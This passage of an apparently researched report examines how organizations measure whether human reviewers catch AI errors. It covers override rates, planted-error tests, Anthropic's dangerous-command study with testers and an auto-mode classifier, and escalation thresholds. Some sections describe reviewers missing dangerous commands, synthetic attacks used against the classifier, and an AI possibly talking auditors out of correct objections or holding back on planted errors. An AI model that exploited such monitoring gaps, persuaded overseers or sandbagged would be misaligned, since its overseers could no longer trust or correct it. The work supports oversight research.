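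D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a small-loan company. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when loan officers approved applicants the AI would have refused, but it had no such records when officers refused applicants the AI would have approved, because no loan was made. If an AI proposes loans and people can veto them, outcome data can therefore reveal the errors that people missed but not whether their vetoes were justified.

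Audits can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, and guessing doesn't help much. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large American city, who overrode an algorithm's recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have reoffended or missed court.

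Cases reached the judges more or less at random, which let Angelova and colleagues get a much clearer answer. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases supply some of the missing outcomes, and the researchers extrapolated the rest from these. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was simply stricter than the algorithm would not count as less accurate.

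On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random. Yet the skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so nobody could have used an override log to tell the two groups apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, similarly concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal.

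An organization could use the same method if it assigned cases to reviewers at random and some reviewers were more lenient than others. A second method is to hide the AI's proposal from the reviewer in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this with a risk assessment tool at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

To see how random assignment helps, imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, with 250 from each group detained. In the group where the judge decided alone, 150 of the released defendants go on to offend. In the group where the judge saw the AI's advice, 120 do. Because of the random assignment, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The judge with the advice must therefore have detained 30 more of them, and so 30 fewer people who would have behaved well.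 That makes 60 fewer mistakes, even though nobody knows how many mistakes remain. (The method assumes that the advice affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision.)

In the real trial, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 24.5% when they had. After seeing it, the judge agreed with the tool more often but was no more accurate. A court that tracked only the override rate might have thought that the judge and the tool were working better together. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on such tools, finds that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

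The tool would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse, though that is weak evidence about current models. These results seem to conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies covered different tools, courts and judges. An organization can't infer from either study whether its own reviewers improve or worsen decisions.

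Neither method solves the problem completely. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that comparing an algorithm with a person is harder when the person knows things that the data leave out. For example, a manager may veto a supplier because of a phone call that nobody recorded. Some cases never produce an outcome because every reviewer refuses them. For these, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests relying partly on judgments that experts consistently agree on. Independent auditors serve much the same purpose, since they can judge a vetoed order without waiting for an outcome.

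### When overrides help and when they hurt

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unplanned test of whether people notice wrong advice. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the software labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", meaning a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time the software miscalculated some inputs and so displayed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

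The workers overrode the "mandatory" label in 34% of all the cases that carried it, and in 43% of those where the correct score would not have triggered it. They still followed more than half of the false labels.

The call workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These visits were a second check on the call workers' judgment, but they covered only the families the call workers had picked.

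The recalculated score only shows what the software would have displayed without the fault, not the child's actual risk. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the recalculated ones. A worker could have good reasons to reject even a correct label, such as a recent investigation of the family. The 34% and 43% therefore show that workers responded to the errors, but they are imperfect measures of the false override rate and the hit rate.

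De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the ratings. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, then divided the total by the number of possible exceptions. The average exception rate was 22%.

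Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time, even compared with other managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Short stays were expensive because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Rejected applicants normally have no job outcomes to compare, but the companies hired some of them a few months later. Those with green ratings stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them, and about 4% longer than the yellow ones, though the 4% difference was too uncertain to mean much. At the companies that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing people who left sooner but worked faster.

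The study's main weakness is that the companies didn't record job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job, the manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant declined. Managers who make many exceptions may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the exceptions caused the shorter stays.

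If those managers had started to trust the test more, their override rate would have fallen and their hires would probably have stayed longer, even if the test had not changed. In Allegheny County, a similar fall in overrides would have sent more investigators to families wrongly labeled "mandatory."

### What agreement rates hide

Researchers have proposed many measures of "appropriate reliance", which roughly means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen of these measures and applies its own set to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In each study, the researchers knew the right answers, and the doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

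The doctors' final decisions matched the AI's advice in 79% of cases. In 72% of cases, they had reached the same answer before seeing the advice, and in only 7% did they switch to it, so the 79% figure alone could overstate the AI's influence. When the doctors and the AI agreed, 12% of the decisions were wrong.

The next table breaks this down by study. The last two columns are approximate because they combine the published agreement figures with the accuracy the researchers reported for each AI system.

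| Study | AI accuracy | Override rate | Agreed decisions that were wrong | Hit rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 80% | 19% | 11% | 55% | 10% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 21% | 27% | 29% | 18% |
| Spine X-rays | 78% | 28% | 4% | 87% | 11% |
| Knee MRI scans | 80% | 29% | 9% | 68% | 19% |

The doctors in the endoscopy and ECG studies overrode the AI about equally often, but those in the endoscopy study caught nearly twice the share of its errors. The ECG task was probably harder for them, since they were right only 56% of the time before they saw any advice. (The X-ray study had just seven doctors and 12 images, so its 87% is the least reliable figure.)

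Because the doctors recorded a first decision, researchers can also separate the AI's influence from the doctors' own skill. Campagner and colleagues describe two measures by Schemmer and colleagues that do this:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

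An organization wants its reviewers to accept close to 100% of the AI's correct decisions and override close to 100% of its wrong ones. If only the acceptance rate for correct decisions is high, reviewers may be accepting everything. If only the override rate for wrong decisions is high, they may be ignoring the AI.

Campagner and colleagues combine these cases and some others into a single score, which was 0.51 for all the studies together. They take this to mean that there is much room for improvement, but the scoring is strict. When a doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor becomes more confident, so a radiologist who was already certain and correct counts as a failure. This may partly explain why the MRI study scored only 0.28, although its radiologists also often rejected correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes.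 The two separate percentages are probably more useful to an organization than the combined score.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) points out that final accuracy can mislead too. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a reviewer overrides 30% of its yes-or-no decisions at random. The final decisions are right 58% of the time. If a new approval screen leads the reviewer to accept everything, accuracy rises to 70%. The company could report that the screen improved decisions by 12 percentage points, although the reviewer no longer catches any errors.

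An organization that doesn't have time to record reviewers' first decisions in every case could record them in a small random sample. It would then learn how often reviewers change their minds and whether the changes improve their decisions.

### Who sets the standard

When these calculations are based on an audit, they treat the auditors' answers as correct, but auditors make mistakes. In the worked example, the auditors judged 3% of the accepted decisions to be wrong. Suppose they find every real error but also wrongly mark 2% of the correct decisions as errors. Then only about 1% of the accepted decisions are really wrong, and the reviewers missed about 100 errors instead of 294. If the count of 150 justified overrides is right, the hit rate is 60%, not 34%. The auditors' small error rate changes the result this much because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones.

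One remedy is to have two auditors judge each case separately and count an error only when both reject the decision. If each wrongly rejects 2% of correct decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly reject only one in 2,500 correct decisions. In practice, difficult cases will confuse both auditors, so the gain will be smaller, and requiring agreement will miss more real errors than a single auditor would. A third auditor can settle disagreements. Publishing how often the auditors disagreed also helps, because a hit rate means little if they disagreed about a tenth of the cases.

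Auditors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that this kind of bias can't be detected from ordinary records alone, and checking for it may take a specially designed experiment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that anyone who publishes medical data explain who chose the labels and how, and point out where the labels depended on individual discretion. An organization could do the same for its audits. If its auditors trained in the same department as its reviewers, they may share the reviewers' blind spots, which would make the hit rate look too high.

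Auditors' own mistakes distort the measured AI error rate more as the AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, auditors get 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The auditors will disagree with the AI in 6.8% of cases, and the AI will be right in nearly three-quarters of those disagreements. An audit that treated the auditors as correct would put the AI's error rate at 6.8%, more than three times its true level. It would also reward reviewers for making the same mistakes as the auditors.

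In that situation, the auditors should probably treat their first answer as provisional. They would decide the case blind, then read the AI's reasons and check any facts on which the two answers depend. But this gives the AI a chance to talk them out of a correct objection, and the experiments on training from human approval suggest that it might succeed. The auditors should therefore change their answer only on the basis of something they can verify, such as a price in the original quote or a test that the code fails. Visible outcomes, such as how long a new worker stays, provide a standard that depends on neither the AI nor the auditors.

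Some disagreements are about aims and have no factual answer, as when judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. The owner has to decide what the company wants and tell the auditors before they start. Otherwise the measured error rate could change from year to year because the company hired auditors with different priorities.

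## Tests that plant known errors in the reviewer's queue

Auditing accepted decisions to find missed errors is slow because few of those decisions are wrong. An organization can instead plant known errors among the AI's real proposals and record how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 70 out of 100 planted errors, their hit rate on those errors is 70%. The organization can measure the false override rate in the same way, by planting decisions it knows to be correct.

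An organization can also use the hit rate to work out the highest error rate the AI could have in reviewed cases. Every caught error counts as an override, so that maximum is the override rate (leaving out planted errors) divided by the hit rate. In the opening example, Organizations A and B both had an override rate of 2%. Reviewers at A would catch 70% of planted errors, so the AI could be wrong in at most about 3% of reviewed cases. Reviewers at B would catch 15%, so the AI could be wrong in up to about 13%. Planted errors can't reveal a problem like Organization C's, where most errors bypassed review.

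This reasoning assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, which may not be true.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted errors for decades. Screeners check X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly any bags contain. In threat image projection, software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, and a message then shows whether they caught or missed the planted threat. If screeners can't see the bag, the software can instead show a complete pre-recorded image of a bag with a threat inside.

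Many countries require airports to use threat image projection. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the American screening agency, describes it as a way to keep officers attentive, evaluate them and plan their training. Under EU rules, many airports' screeners must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 screeners there to rate how realistic the images looked, and the screeners found 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners found 65% of the images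 unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the 88% hit rate overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The images they identified can explain only part of the overstatement, because even if screeners caught all of them, they also caught about 82% of the others. But a real attacker might hide a bomb better than any image in the system's library does. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the overstatement, but it is a reason not to assume that screeners who score high on planted threats would detect real ones as often.

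The scores seem more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better on a certification test. Some evidence suggests that the system also improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't check the American results because the performance data are classified.

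### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found much the same in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. About 0.3% of the clinic's ordinary cases showed cancer, and the planted cases raised this to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 planted cases in one session, half of which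 showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two readings differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But people may concentrate harder when they know that researchers are scoring them, which could explain part of the gap.

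Detection may get much worse when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an AI errs once in 1,000 decisions, its reviewers would be looking for errors as rare as the targets in the second group.

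Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers' miss rate therefore rises from 12% to 30%, as in the clinic study. Uncaught errors still fall from 1.2% of decisions to 0.3%, a factor of four. But justified overrides fall from 8.8% to 0.7%, a factor of more than 12. An owner who assumed that uncaught errors fell in proportion to overrides would overestimate the improvement.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before they reported one, but there was no consistent change in how well they could tell targets from other items. If reviewers behave this way, h and f fall together, and an organization can raise the hit rate only by accepting more false overrides. (The smaller studies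 tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller.)

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue instead that people who rarely find anything start to think about something else. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after about one in four searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that is right, more varied work or shorter sessions might raise h without raising f. But the study relied on people to report their own lapses, and searching for a letter 1,420 times is probably duller than most approval work.

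Most of the remedies that researchers have tried don't work. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven in 2007, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was to insert bursts of images in which targets were common and tell people after each of these images whether they had been right. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that people saw ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, interspersed among 1,000 images of which 2% had a target. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

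Later attempts have had similar trouble. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this didn't help. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but a screener who did this would flag something in every bag. The effect came back when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the item was a target.

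Feedback on ordinary cases may make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution about reporting targets in studies that gave feedback after every image, perhaps because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that no target was there. In the chatbot experiment where feedback seemed to help, the AI was wrong about half the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, feedback on every decision may mainly teach reviewers to expect no errors, whereas feedback on planted errors reminds them that errors can occur.

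### When the test changes the reviewer

Becker and colleagues spread planted targets through the task at random instead of bunching them. In one experiment, people searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted more often, which may explain the improvement.

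Planted errors could direct a reviewer's attention in the same way. If an organization plants only inflated prices, its managers may learn to look at prices. Their score on the planted errors would then rise, but they would miss as many fake suppliers as before. Becker and colleagues used very simple shapes, and they think varied plants from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of that category. Nobody has tested this for the kinds of error an AI purchasing agent makes.

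Reviewers can become more watchful without becoming more accurate. Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in Australian screening. Their participants, who were not radiologists, searched for letters or simulated tumors. In the new arrangement, one person read each image instead of two and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the version with simulated tumors, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Neither version gave convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with a target from images without one. In the version with letters, they took 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 14 under the old arrangement.

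An organization that plants errors often will probably measure a higher hit rate than its reviewers would have without the plants. This does no harm while the planting continues, as long as the plants resemble the real errors, because the reviewers then watch more closely for those too. But if a company runs a two-week test in which one item in ten is a plant, reports a hit rate of 90% and stops planting, that figure no longer describes its reviewers. A company that only wants to measure the hit rate should plant errors rarely. If its reviewers see 10,000 proposals a month and the AI errs in 1% of them, adding 20 planted errors raises the share of wrong items only to 1.2%.

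### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

The planted-error test closest to the work of an AI-staffed organization is one Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

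The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automatic classifier that replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's totals are enough to fill in this table.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
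| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. An organization that adds a human reviewer behind an automatic one can't assume that the person will catch their usual share of what the automatic one misses.

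The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this, but so could the low-prevalence effect, since a tester who has seen 50 safe commands has good reason to expect another. Giving some testers a break just before the dangerous prompt would help separate the two, because a break relieves tiredness but doesn't make dangerous commands more common. The late group may also have contained more careless people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people, and those who click without reading get through more prompts. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

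Ordinary users might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the testers knew they were being watched, which often makes people more careful. The study also covered only one kind of error. A developer who approves a dangerous command without reading it might still notice that the agent had misunderstood the task. The results also may not apply to a manager who approves ten orders a day, since the testers were answering a stream of prompts.

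Anthropic's interest in the result is a further reason for caution. Willison reports that an Anthropic employee, Cat Wu, had already told him that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer" and that the company would publish evaluations in the coming weeks. Wu may well have seen the results by then. More importantly, Anthropic gave no false override rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

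Despite these limits, the human result supports the view that many of the people who approve 97% of prompts are not reading them closely. The sample is large, the commands were clearly dangerous, and even if ordinary users rejected such commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve about 59% of them. The evidence that the classifier is better overall is weaker, because that also depends on how much safe work it blocks.

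### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86 to the power of 20). So a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors may still miss up to 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With a perfect score, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so a reviewer would have to catch all of about 300 to show a miss rate below 1%.

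| Planted errors | Highest likely miss rate if reviewers catch all of them | Likely hit rate if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 48–85% |
| 50 | 6% | 56–81% |
| 100 | 3% | 60–78% |
| 300 | 1% | 65–75% |

The clinic study, with 50 planted cancers and a hit rate of 70%, matches the second row. These ranges also assume the planted errors are independent. A test with twenty copies of the same pricing mistake gives little evidence of whether reviewers would catch a different kind of mistake.

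Planting errors still takes much less work than auditing. In the earlier audit example, 100 planted errors would reduce the uncertainty in the hit rate about as much as checking 1,000 accepted decisions.

Detecting a decline in the hit rate takes many planted errors. Suppose the rate drops from 70% to 50% from one year to the next. A company would need about 93 planted errors in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With only 20 a year, it would expect its reviewers to catch 14 and then 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

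Judging individual reviewers is even harder. If a company gives each of ten reviewers ten planted errors and requires them to catch seven, a reviewer with a true hit rate of 80% will fail about 12% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 50% will pass about 17% of the time. The company could combine several months of results before acting on anyone's score, or report only the team's overall result. Anthropic's study planted only one error per person, so it can't show whether a seventh of the testers were reliably careful or all of them were careful a seventh of the time.

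### Making the plants realistic and safe

An organization can make planted errors more realistic by reusing real ones. Evans and colleagues planted mammograms from women whose cancer a biopsy had later confirmed, including some that an earlier radiologist had read as normal. A company could do the same with bad orders it found through audits or customer complaints, after changing the names and dates. But this method leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

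If an AI has learned to write summaries that win approval, its real errors may be much more persuasive than errors that people invent. The company could instead ask the same AI to write the planted proposals and argue for them as well as it can. The company would then have to make sure that the AI was not holding back and that any evidence a careful reviewer might check actually existed.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors. None of the radiologists in the clinic study reported noticing one, but each saw only about eight test cases in nine months. Airport screeners, who routinely see false threats, recognize some of them. In an approval queue, reviewers might spot a planted error because the supplier has no past orders, or because a batch of odd requests arrives every Monday. A reviewer who looks for these signs can catch every planted error without reading the real proposals.

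Changing the planted errors regularly makes this harder, and so does holding some back. Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, held some back when they tested the auto mode classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. A company could likewise train its reviewers on one set of planted errors and measure their hit rate on another.

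Planted errors can do real damage if people or agents act on them outside the test. Anthropic avoided this by changing only what the tester saw, and Evans and colleagues used fictitious patient names and kept the planted cases out of the official records. An AI-staffed organization would need to block a planted order after a manager approves it but before any other agent sees the approval. Otherwise, an inventory agent might make room for 400 chairs that will never arrive. Refusals can also do harm, because a manager who sees a forged price under a real supplier's name may stop trusting that supplier unless someone explains the test straight away.

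The tests also affect how reviewers feel about their employer. Chen and Howe told their participants about the plants because they thought a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. Evans and colleagues compromised by getting the radiologists' consent without telling them which cases were fake. This should work in a company too, although reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual. Screeners apparently like threat image projection when it makes a dull job more interesting, but Riz à Porta and colleagues expect unrealistic images to make the scores less motivating. Reviewers would have even more reason to resent losing a bonus for missing a planted error that no real AI would make.

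## How triage decides which cases people see

Planted errors can show how carefully reviewers check the cases in their queue, but not whether the right cases get there. Political scientists have long treated control over which matters come up for decision as a form of power. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by studying who got their way in important decisions. They argued that people also have power if they can prevent a matter from being decided, for example by defending procedural rules that keep it off the agenda.

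One of those colleagues, Robert Dahl, had studied New Haven, Connecticut, where a citizens' commission didn't veto the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might be so powerful that the mayor proposed only what it would accept. The bargaining models produce the same ambiguity about what an absence of vetoes means.

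In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making". An AI-staffed organization could do this without anyone intending it. If its agents ask managers to approve furniture orders but set the hiring criteria themselves, the managers may refuse a tenth of the orders and still have no say in who gets hired.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the concept of nondecisions mixes covert control with a general bias in how a community works. The difference also matters in an AI-staffed organization, where an agent might keep a case from a manager, or the people who wrote the escalation rules might never have thought of cases like it. In either situation, the organization has an advantage over researchers who study city politics, because its log should still contain the cases an agent handled without asking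 anyone, so someone can review them later.

### Escalation thresholds

The usual technical form of triage is selective prediction, in which a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to someone else. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out the best rule for when a system should decline to answer. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed learning to defer, in which the system can also take account of how well the person is likely to do, so it may keep a hard case if the person would probably do no better.

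The best escalation threshold depends on what reviews and errors cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that the AI should act alone when its chance of being right is above 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $200, the AI should act alone when its chance of being right is above 95%.

This formula assumes that the reviewer always gets the case right. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors saves less money per review, so the threshold falls to 1 − 10/(0.7 × 200), or about 93%. If the reviewer catches only 15% of errors, it falls to 67%. It makes sense to skip reviews that cost more than they save, but the organization might do better to find out why its reviewers miss so many errors.

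The threshold strongly affects the override rate. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, gives each one a confidence score, and gets 230 wrong. The 500 least certain decisions contain 100 of the errors, the next 1,500 contain 90, and the other 8,000 contain 40. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see and never override a correct decision.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
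|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 least certain | 100 | 70 | 14% | 160 |
| The 2,000 least certain | 190 | 133 | 6.7% | 97 |
| All 10,000 | 230 | 161 | 1.6% | 69 |

The override rate falls from 14% to 1.6% because people review more decisions, and they catch more than twice as many errors. Overrides as a share of all 10,000 decisions rise from 0.7% to 1.6%. It helps to report both figures, because an owner who saw only the override rate might think the reviewers had given up.

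Reviewing everything is still a poor use of time. Reviewers catch one error in every seven decisions among the 500 least certain, but only one in every 286 among the 8,000 most certain. At three minutes each, those 8,000 reviews take 400 hours and catch 28 errors. If reviewers wrongly rejected 0.4% of the correct decisions in that group, they would introduce about 32 errors, more than they caught.

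The example also assumes that people catch 70% of errors however many cases they read. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews and then became less reliable with each one. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about real people. But it shows how much the results of review depend on whether reviewers tire. In the worked example, if reading all 10,000 decisions cut the reviewers' hit rate below 58%, they would catch fewer errors than if they had read only 2,000.

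*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) builds such limits into the triage, which then has to take account of the queue as well as the case. These limits are sensible, but they make the override rate depend partly on how many reviewers the company employs. Suppose the AI's workload doubles to 20,000 similar decisions, and people still have time for only 500. Those 500 should contain at least 100 errors, so the override rate will stay at 14% or rise. Meanwhile, the number of errors that get through will rise from 160 to between 320 and 390.

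### Errors the AI is sure about

Triage works well in these examples because the AI is usually uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose a new version makes 400 errors a month but is confident about nearly all of them, so only 30 are among the 500 least certain decisions. The reviewers catch 21 of those, and the override rate drops from 14% to 4.2%. Errors that get through rise from 160 to 379, although the reviewers read as many cases as before, just as carefully.

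How likely this is depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Among the half of the answers in which each system was most confident, 16% to 26% were wrong, compared with 24% to 34% of all answers. The systems were more accurate when they were more confident, but a company that reviewed only the less confident half would still have let through many errors.

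Some Gemini models gave 100% confidence scores on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones that have the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels. To reach 76% accuracy under the study's rules, it had to send every case to a person.

More accurate systems were not generally better at detecting their own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were right about equally often (72.5% and 72.8%), but people had to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's to reach the 76% target. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and did not test this with clinicians.

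On some tasks, a model's confidence may be useless for triage. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task about the age of an author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. An organization should check whether confidence scores predict accuracy on its own kind of work before it relies on them for triage.

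### Triage in coding agents

Coding agents already use triage on a large scale. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without a check, and users' narrow permission rules still apply. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can inspect and undo those changes later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier that Anthropic compared with human testers.

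The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If no user is available then, the program stops.

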